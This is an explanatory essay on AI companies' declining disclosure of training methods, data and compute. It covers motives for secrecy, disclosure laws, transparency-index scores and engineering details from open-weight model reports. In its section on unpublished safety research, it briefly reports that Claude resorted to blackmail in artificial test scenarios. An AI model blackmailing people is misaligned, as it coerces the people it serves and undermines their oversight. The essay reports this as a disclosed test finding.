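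By 2023 the argument had grown broader. Sutskever told The Verge that the reasons for withholding GPT-4's details were "self evident", in a passage that downes.ca reproduces. He also said that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake, because it makes no sense to open-source AI if it will one day be extremely powerful. A post on timboucher.ca quotes this answer but concludes that technology so dangerous should not belong to a for-profit company.

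The safety argument for secrecy is stronger for weights than for training methods, which are useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Almost the only organisations that could use a frontier model's training methods are other frontier developers and governments. Withholding methods for safety therefore keeps them from nearly the same people as withholding them for profit, and outsiders usually can't tell which motive was decisive.

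A stronger version of the argument concerns governments and the pace of progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could save an adversary years of work, and that some methods might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Whether this kind of secrecy helps depends largely on how soon rivals would find the same methods themselves. If they would need only a few months, withholding the methods delays them only slightly. Anthropic also trains frontier models, which puts pressure on its rivals whether or not it publishes its methods.

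### Safety research that stays internal

Some AI safety researchers argue that companies also withhold part of their research on making models safer, which they should be eager to share if safety were the main reason for secrecy. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Another former employee described a growing number of hurdles to publication and said it was especially hard to publish a problem without a solution.

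The people who approve publication may have commercial reasons to withhold safety research. Business customers want reliable models, so a technique that prevents bad behaviour is a selling point, and a company may prefer to keep it exclusive. Publishing a failure can also bring bad press. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model would sometimes resort to blackmail in artificial test scenarios, and many news articles treated this as a flaw unique to Claude. A competitor might reasonably conclude that it was safer to say nothing. Such secrecy would lead several teams to solve the same problem separately, and some companies would build more capable models without safety techniques that others already had.

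Something similar seems to have happened in the car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that self-driving car companies rarely share crash data partly because they see their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Developers also have innocent reasons not to publish. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to justify the time. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are largely free to publish, but that their teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Some safety research also makes models more useful. OpenAI's researchers helped develop RLHF to make models follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial chatbots. Anthropic says it decides case by case whether to publish, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up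 the development of more capable models, with a formal review for difficult cases.

The innocent explanations probably account for most of the unpublished work, and even people who worry about hoarding tend to accept this. The evidence for deliberate hoarding consists mainly of accounts from a few current and former employees. Companies have also published safety results that embarrassed them, including Anthropic's blackmail tests and Google's account of its misapplied penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets its members share safety information with one another, but research shared this way may never reach the public.

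### Copyright suits

Developers do not usually mention copyright when they explain why they withhold their data. Sutskever told The Verge that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Critics suspect that the companies are also afraid of being sued, and the early lawsuits are some evidence for this.

In June 2023 two authors sued OpenAI, using the GPT-3 paper as evidence. The paper gave the number of tokens in two book collections without naming them. The plaintiffs' lawyers used these figures to estimate that the larger collection held nearly 300,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. The following month, other authors sued Meta, whose paper on the first Llama model had named Books3, a collection that contained pirated copies. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that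 described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. Meta had presumably written most of that paper before the suit, so it may already have become more cautious.

The origin of training data can decide a copyright case. In June 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims. Developers can therefore have a strong legal motive to be vague about their sources.

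Fear of lawsuits over training data doesn't explain why developers withhold other details. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's learning rate and parameter count, and no author could sue over either. Secrecy is also weak protection once a case begins, because a court can order a company to show its data to the other side.

### Weak patents and the difficulty of keeping secrets

An inventor normally gets a patent in exchange for publishing the invention, but algorithms are hard to patent. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. European law excludes mathematical methods "as such" from patents. In 2025 a US appeals court applied the *Alice* rule to machine learning and rejected patents that only used standard methods on a new kind of data.

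Even a valid patent on a training method would be hard to enforce. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and a rival could read one and use the method inside its own data centre, leaving little trace. Trade secret law suits such methods better. It protects information that has value because others don't know it, for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing the method in a paper ends the protection.

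But weak patents cannot explain why companies began to withhold their methods around 2023. The *Alice* ruling was nine years old by then, and Google and OpenAI had published freely for most of that time. Google's patent on the transformer has not stopped rivals from building on the design. The legal position has also improved for developers. In September 2025 the US patent office reversed its rejection of a DeepMind application for a way of training a model on new tasks without losing its skill at old ones, and later made the decision a precedent for its examiners. Companies probably rely on secrecy because they find patents inadequate, but that inadequacy is probably not the main cause of the change.

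Methods are harder to keep secret than weights. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a company can store on a few guarded servers. But the main lesson of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, can be stated in one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain these methods. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also consider employees who share too much in casual talk or conference presentations a major risk.

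The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification and programmes to detect insider threats. The top two would need isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, personnel checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of these measures, and the measures would slow research, because researchers work by discussing ideas.

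Reviewing papers blocks only one of these routes. According to Nolan, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements forbid departing staff to hand over documents or trade secrets, but these people still remember which approaches failed. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, also doesn't enforce most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. If DeepMind's rules did push some researchers to leave, those researchers may have taken know-how to the same companies from which DeepMind was withholding papers.

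### What the law requires

Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that require AI developers to disclose information. The table shows who receives the information and what it covers.

| Law | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | EU and national regulators, on request | Training method, architecture, data, compute |
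| EU AI Act, information for other businesses | Companies that build the model into their products | Architecture, size, data; not the training method |
| EU AI Act, training summary | The public | Data only |
| California AB 2013 | The public | Data only |
| California SB 53 | The public; some reports to the state | Risk and safety |
| New York RAISE Act | The public; some reports to the state | Risk and safety |

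Only the EU AI Act requires developers to document their training methods, under rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025. A developer must record the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, the number of parameters, the compute and the training time. This covers much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, although developers need not include the failed experiments behind their design choices. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can request this documentation but must protect any trade secrets in it. The Act exempts some open-source models unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times the compute of GPT-3.

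The public gets much less. The Act requires a public summary of the training content, but its preamble says the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. In practice, a developer may disclose very little. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists kinds of site instead of domain names. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

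California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also covers only data. Developers must post a summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted work or personal information. They must also describe how they cleaned or modified the data and why, which is the closest the law comes to covering training methods. The summary need only be high-level, and the law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force developers to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

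California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk from models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It applies to developers that have trained such a model or begun to, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new frontier model that summarises the results of those assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models that they use internally. The law does not require them to explain how they trained a model. A company may include the report in a system card, so the law does not change the tendency of system cards to cover safety in more detail than training.

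SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it covers risk and safety, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It doesn't require developers to disclose their training methods, even to that office.

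## Measurements of the decline

The law guarantees the public little beyond a summary of the training data, so measuring disclosure requires checking what developers publish. Comparing a few companies' reports can't show whether the industry discloses less than it used to. Researchers have tried to find out by scoring companies' disclosures, counting their papers and tallying how many models have known training compute.

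### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that companies adapt to many uses.) The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release.

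All-or-nothing scoring can hide partial disclosure. To earn the point for basic model properties, for example, a company must disclose the model's size, components, architecture, and input and output types. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Google and OpenAI among six companies that earned no points for information about the model. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 models were mixtures of experts, but it scored the same as a company that disclosed nothing.

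For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship models. Seven did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The team compiled reports for six more companies, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

For those six companies, the team also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of public sources. On an average of 8 indicators per company, the agent missed information that the researchers had found, and on 13 it found information that they had missed. However, it added information on at most one upstream indicator for any company, so the researchers had probably overlooked little public information about how these companies build their models.

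Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond initially to its scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much work its staff put into answering.

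### The scores from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents | The original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, six by the team | 55 new, 36 changed, 9 kept |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the latest results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Of the nine companies scored in both of the last two editions, seven lost points. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5, Amazon by 2 and AI21 Labs by fewer than ten. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, gained points, and IBM's 95 is the index's highest score so far. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta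 and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025.

Companies scored lowest on the 34 upstream indicators, of which 20 are about data, nine about compute, three about training methods, and two about cost and organisation. The median company earned 6 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13 of 30 on indicators about the model itself and 18 of 36 on those about its use after release. Upstream scores ranged from 0 to 34.

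The frontier developers did worse than the averages suggest. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged around five times as many upstream points as the other nine, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Since the average for all 13 was 9.2, the four must have averaged about 21 points and the nine about 4.

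Open-weight developers can also score low. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Islam and Zaman found the same gap in all 41 releases they audited.

*The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an older report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), found a similar pattern. The seven models it scored did worst on technical transparency, and most failed every technical measure. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 came first with 88.9 out of 100, ahead of Gemini 1.5 with 62.5, OpenAI's o1-preview with 44.7 and Grok-2 with 19.4. ARI also complained that companies released major updates without detailed documentation, so the public knew less about a model the longer it was in use.

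### Is the fall real?

The index rose by 21 points and then fell by 17 in a little over two years, partly because its method kept changing.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the team now asked companies for reports, in which they could disclose information they had never published. On average, companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of these earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the 37 of 2023. Some of the new information was easy to disclose. For example, several companies earned points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data. Several also disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time.

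The 2025 edition had mostly new indicators, and many were stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by naming the supplier that has the figure. Overall, the changes probably lowered scores, but measuring by how much would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

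The companies in the sample also changed. In 2024 the team scored only companies that had agreed to write a report, 14 of the 19 it contacted. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed, and the team scored six others anyway. The 2024 average therefore covers only volunteers, which were presumably more open than those that declined.

Changes in which companies the team scored account for at least about 7 points of the 17-point fall in the average score, based on the published figures. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The nine that had also been in the 2024 edition averaged about 49. Seven of these nine lost about 100 points in total, IBM gained at least 10 and Writer also gained, so the nine lost at most about 10 points each on average. The stricter indicators probably account for part of the rest of the fall.

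The changes for individual companies are also hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could explain much of its fall, but Anthropic made the same change and lost only 5 points. Meta and OpenAI wrote reports in both years and still lost 29 and 14 points. Meta did not publish a technical report on Llama 4, the model the team scored, which is consistent with its fall.

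A better test is whether a company still discloses a fact that it used to disclose, because changes to the index's indicators can't affect the answer. Wan and colleagues give AI21 Labs as an example. In 2024 the company reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its flagship model, and emitting between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures but still had the third-highest score. AI21 Labs may have released the 2024 figures only because the index team asked, since new information made up about half of its points that year. If so, it had disclosed them for only one edition of the index before stopping.

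OpenAI's and Google's reversals are harder to explain away. OpenAI published the parameter count and training compute for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and Google did much the same between the first PaLM and PaLM 2. Both companies had made the original disclosures in ordinary research papers, without an index prompting them. The reversals happened by 2023, before the first edition of the index came out, so the index can't show how far disclosure had already fallen.

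The real decline is therefore smaller than 17 points, but the index doesn't show how much smaller. It gives stronger evidence of the level of disclosure than of the trend. An average of about 4 points out of 34 is very low, even allowing for strict indicators and uncooperative companies.

Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, but its scores are for models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition.

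### Counting papers

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies research practices, and colleagues released a preprint on how much AI companies publish. Ioannidis had pointed out in 2015 that Theranos, a blood-testing company that later turned out to be a fraud, lacked peer-reviewed research, and he wanted to know whether valuable AI companies had similarly thin publication records. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a China Science Daily article, describes the study (许, 2026).

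Ioannidis and colleagues searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They kept only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, to exclude work in which the company played a minor part. This left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

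More than half of the 317 companies had no papers that met the criteria. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more such papers. Together, the companies' papers made up about a thousandth of the AI papers published in 2025.

Avijit Ghosh, of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, pointed out that the study did not track blog posts and technical reports, which AI companies often use to release research because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thinks the important question is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them. By that standard, a blog post with released weights can be more useful than a peer-reviewed paper without them.

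The objection weakens the study's main finding, especially for frontier developers, whose main documents are now system cards and launch posts. It is a weak defense of the companies' disclosure of training methods, which those documents barely describe. A count of papers can also overstate disclosure. The GPT-4 technical report was released as a preprint and, if it met the authorship criteria, would count as much as the far more detailed GPT-3 paper.

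The sample is also poorly suited to studying the frontier. It presumably leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest publishers of AI research, because they are not private companies. Many of the unicorns build products on other companies' models and may have no training methods to describe. Citations also build up over many years, so OpenAI's large share probably comes in large part from papers published in its more open period and is a poor measure of how open the company is now. The reported results combine the whole period, so they can't show whether companies began to publish less after 2023.

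### How many models have a known training compute

Disclosure of training compute is easier to track than disclosure of methods, because compute is a single number that every developer knows. Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, meaning those that were the best of their time on a recognised test, have over 1,000 citations, have a million monthly users or are of similar historical importance. If a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, Epoch tries to estimate it.

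According to *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), half of the models have no figure, not even an estimate. Most of the rest have only Epoch's estimates, and figures from developers are rare. The gaps are largest at the frontier. Ritchie's timeline of leading models, which presumably begins after GPT-3, includes no figures from developers, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate.

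The estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), an article published by Our World in Data. If Epoch AI estimates a model's compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, so the model could fall on either side of both the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. A factor of 30 is larger than the thirteenfold difference in compute between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Scout, which came out five years apart. Epoch AI has counted 33 models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but some models near that threshold may be misclassified.

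Bachler and Ritchie want reliable compute figures because they would help to separate two causes of AI progress. One is more compute, which depends on chip factories, power plants and data centres that take years to build. The other is what they call know-how, meaning better algorithms and training methods, which faces fewer physical limits. If know-how is responsible for most of the recent progress, capabilities could improve very quickly, and governments would have little time to react. With reliable compute figures, outsiders could estimate how much of each improvement compute does not explain. That remainder would be the best available measure of the total value of the methods that companies withhold, though it would not reveal any individual method.

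A rough estimate of compute is much less useful for this purpose, particularly if an outsider bases it on the model's performance, because it then assumes a relationship between compute and performance, which is what Bachler and Ritchie want to measure.

Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent". Ritchie argues that developers already know these numbers, because they have to report them to regulators, and could publish them the same day. Kevin Lacker replied in a comment on Ritchie's post that companies count FLOP differently, so their figures would not be consistent.

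The objection is fair, but a common definition would meet most of it. The definition would have to specify, for example, whether to include experiments as well as the final run, which the index covers with separate indicators. It would also have to specify whether to include the compute used to produce synthetic data, which matters for a model like GPT-6 Astra because it was trained partly on the outputs of at least three earlier models. Even inconsistent figures would probably be better than estimates that may be 30 times too high or too low.

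### The work that no measure counts

The index counts disclosures that meet fixed criteria, Ioannidis and colleagues counted papers, and Epoch's database records the compute of individual models. None of these counts the task population, which includes unpublished work.

The index comes closest, with indicators for total compute including experiments, how compute is divided between teams, and how staff are organised. A company could meet all three without describing a single experiment. It would disclose how much computing power its data team used, but not what the team tried, how often it failed or how much of the work AI agents did. Only three of the 100 indicators are about training methods. They cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the release of code. A company could meet these three by publishing the method it chose, without the alternatives it rejected.

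Without a count of all the research a company does, existing measures can also miss a decline in disclosure. Suppose a company's staff complete 1,000 research tasks a year and describe 100 of them in papers. Some years later, its AI agents complete 100,000 tasks a year, and the company still describes 100. The share of its work that outsiders can see would have fallen from 10% to 0.1%, but its index score, number of papers and compute disclosures could all have stayed the same.

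## What detailed reports on open-weight models show about the work

There is no public measure of the work behind a model, but a few developers, most of whom also release their weights, have described parts of it in detail. Their reports give enough figures to show what kinds of task a large training run involves. Since 2025, researchers have also traced which of the methods came from published papers and how much computing their development took.

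### Keeping a run going

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, so that other researchers could study one that large. Meta said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook. *OPT* (2022), the paper on the model, reports that training used 992 Nvidia A100 chips.

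Machines failed repeatedly while Meta was training OPT-175B. Over two months, staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and software restarted it an estimated 70 times or more, according to *OPT Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, a summary of the paper. That is roughly one restart every 14 hours. The job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the training logbook. The notes also show that Meta withheld its cloud provider's name from the logbook, where staff call it only "CSP" or "cloud". In a companion logbook, the same tools have "azure" in their names, which points to Microsoft.

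Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 shows how much of the work of handling interruptions the company had automated. Meta trained the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 chips. In one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of hardware problems. Staff had to make a significant intervention only three times, and Meta counted more than 90% of the time as effective training.

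Those 419 stops amount to about one per chip every 50,000 hours, or six years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same rate. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 such chips, about the number OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, would have a failure every half hour. Epoch AI still expects companies to be able to train on millions of chips if they keep backup copies of the model in the chips' own memory.

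Meta's research clusters automatically check every machine every five minutes, and file systems cause many of their failed jobs, according to *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters*, a set of notes on a paper by Meta. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture for supercomputer users who are new to training language models, also covers failures and shared file systems, along with saving checkpoints and automatic restarts. The lecturer presents these topics as lessons from real runs rather than a survey of research.

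### Loss spikes

A run can also go wrong while every machine is working. The model's prediction error, or loss, may suddenly jump, and sometimes it doesn't come back down. When this happened to OPT-175B, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with V4, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for each token. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by the formula from the GPT-3 paper comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31 times GPT-3's training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily, because the spikes returned. The company's engineers linked them to extreme values in the expert layers and concluded that the router, which chooses the experts for each token, was making the problem worse.

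DeepSeek found two remedies for the spikes. One was to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so the software does it only after detecting a spike and returning the run to a slightly earlier point. The other was to cap certain values inside each expert at 10. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either works.

Other reports describe no such trouble. DeepSeek said that it never had to roll back the training of V3, the previous generation. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said it had pre-trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens "with zero loss spike", which it credited to a change in the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters. These claims may well be true, but reporting a smooth run is also good publicity. DeepSeek describes V4's spikes in the same passage as the fix, and doesn't say how many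 there were or how much computing time was lost to them.

To find the cause of a spike, engineers want to repeat the step and get the same result. This is difficult because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms, and thousands of processors working in parallel don't always finish in the same order. DeepSeek rewrote many of its low-level programs so that repeated calculations would match to the last bit.

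### Communication and memory

A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. To avoid leaving chips idle, DeepSeek divided V4's experts into small groups, and each chip computes one group while the data for the next is on its way. With this overlap, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a well-optimized version without it.

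DeepSeek also calculated how fast the connections between chips need to be. If h is the number of values that represent a token and d is the internal width of an expert, each visit to an expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes. For the larger V4 model, where d is 3,072, the ratio is

6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

If a chip can do at most 6,144 operations in the time its connection takes to move one byte, DeepSeek can move data during the computation without adding time. Faster connections would then bring little benefit.

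The company had a particular reason to care about communication between chips because it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

Memory needs similar attention. V4's optimizer, Muon, has to work on a whole matrix of parameters at a time, so DeepSeek could not use the standard method of splitting each matrix across chips. Instead, it distributed whole matrices among the chips as evenly as possible, which took less than 10% extra memory.

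Sometimes developers change the model to suit the chip. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, and a 47-page report. K3 uses a new kind of attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, that lets older information fade. The fast way of computing it divides by a number that can get extremely small, so the result can be too large for the low-precision formats that chips handle best. Diogenes and Oratis explain in *Kimi K3*, their study notes on the report, that Moonshot limited how much can fade at each token, which keeps the result in range.

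The calculation could then move to the chip's matrix units. On an H100, these do about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the general-purpose units, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It is hard to say whether this change was research or engineering.

### Small trials, data and practice environments

Moonshot had first tried the new attention in October 2025, in a model with 48 billion parameters. K3 has 58 times as many. Each of its expert layers has 896 experts, of which a token activates 16, and without correction a few popular experts would get most of the training. DeepSeek's method for V3, which had worked well for other models, adjusts each expert's popularity by a fixed amount after every step. With this many experts, that either overshoots or takes too long, so Moonshot calculates the correction directly from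 each batch of text, codepointer reports. Meta had also run into the limits of transferring results from small experiments with its OPT-175B model, and a talk listed by the conference series @Scale covered them.

The reports disclose rules for filtering data more readily than quantities. For Llama 3, Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. For V4, DeepSeek removed web pages that came from templates or automatic generators, because training on such text can make a model worse. It also looked for long documents such as scientific papers. Meta said it had chosen its mix of sources by experiment, and DeepSeek listed its main kinds of text, but neither gave the proportions. Both were less specific about the mix than OpenAI was in the GPT-3 paper.

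Teaching models to act as agents is a newer part of post-training. To teach K3, Moonshot ran it in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where a model can run programs without doing damage. The company released the software that manages the sandboxes, its attention code, and its library for communication between experts.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Some of this work eventually becomes a paper that other developers use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies such papers by listing the pre-training methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, including those that the developers cited as inspiration. The list has 36 innovations, 24 in Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3, with five in both.

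For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper. He also estimated how many operations per second the hardware could perform. The transformer paper, for example, reports experiments on a single machine with eight chips, and Barnett estimates their total at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training the largest Llama 3 model took nearly a million times as much.

| Category | Innovations | From universities | Example | Most compute for one innovation (FLOP) |
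|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 | DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 | Deleting repeated lines | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Efficiencies | 7 | 2 | Low-precision numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | The Chinchilla rule | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Training on many chips | 9 | 1 | Splitting a model's layers between chips | 7.0 × 10²² |
| Training process | 6 | 1 | Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ |

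Barnett attributes 29 of the innovations to companies and seven to universities. Six of the seven university papers used less than 10²¹ FLOP. Companies produced 11 of the 12 innovations that took more than 10²² FLOP. The one that used the most compute, a method of training models to predict several tokens at once, took more than GPT-3.

Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a model to check that it will be as good. But they may need many chips at once, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

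About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with no more than eight H100s. This suggests that a small team can still invent something useful, although the compute used for innovations that needed a significant amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett counts only the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced a method, but testing the method at large scale may take much more. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to test an existing method that trains a model to fill gaps in the middle of a text, compared with 6.6 × 10²² in the original paper. Published trials of the five catalogued innovations that came from DeepSeek took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. That is about a sixth of the compute for V3's final training run, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.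 The real share was probably higher, since the papers omit most failed attempts.

The catalogue also gives a rough idea of which tasks lead to papers. Sixteen of the 36 innovations make calculations more efficient or spread them over more chips, so communication and memory engineering is well represented. None is a method for recovering from a hardware failure or a loss spike, and only four concern data, even though Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain in efficiency. Barnett did not set out to survey conferences, and there are papers on reliability, including Meta's. But repairs, data mixes and checks of other people's methods are often specific to one cluster or model, and they seem to appear mainly in logbooks, talks and long technical reports.

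The catalogue also excludes closed models and post-training, and it may overstate the companies' share because developers tend to cite their own colleagues.

### Gains that grow with scale

If testing a method at full size is so expensive, it matters how much of the method's value appears only at that size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

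One study changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Because improvements overlap, combining the gains claimed in separate papers overstates progress.

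The team then trained models of different sizes and fitted scaling laws to them. Suppose the old method's error above the minimum falls as C^(−b₁) and the new method's as C^(−b₂). The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then

f(C) = k · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If b₂ is larger, the saving grows as compute grows. Replacing the later refinements to the transformer barely changed the exponent, but the transformer had a larger one than the LSTM, which fits the widening advantage described in the first section. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, that advantage was 352-fold.

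The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text added another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

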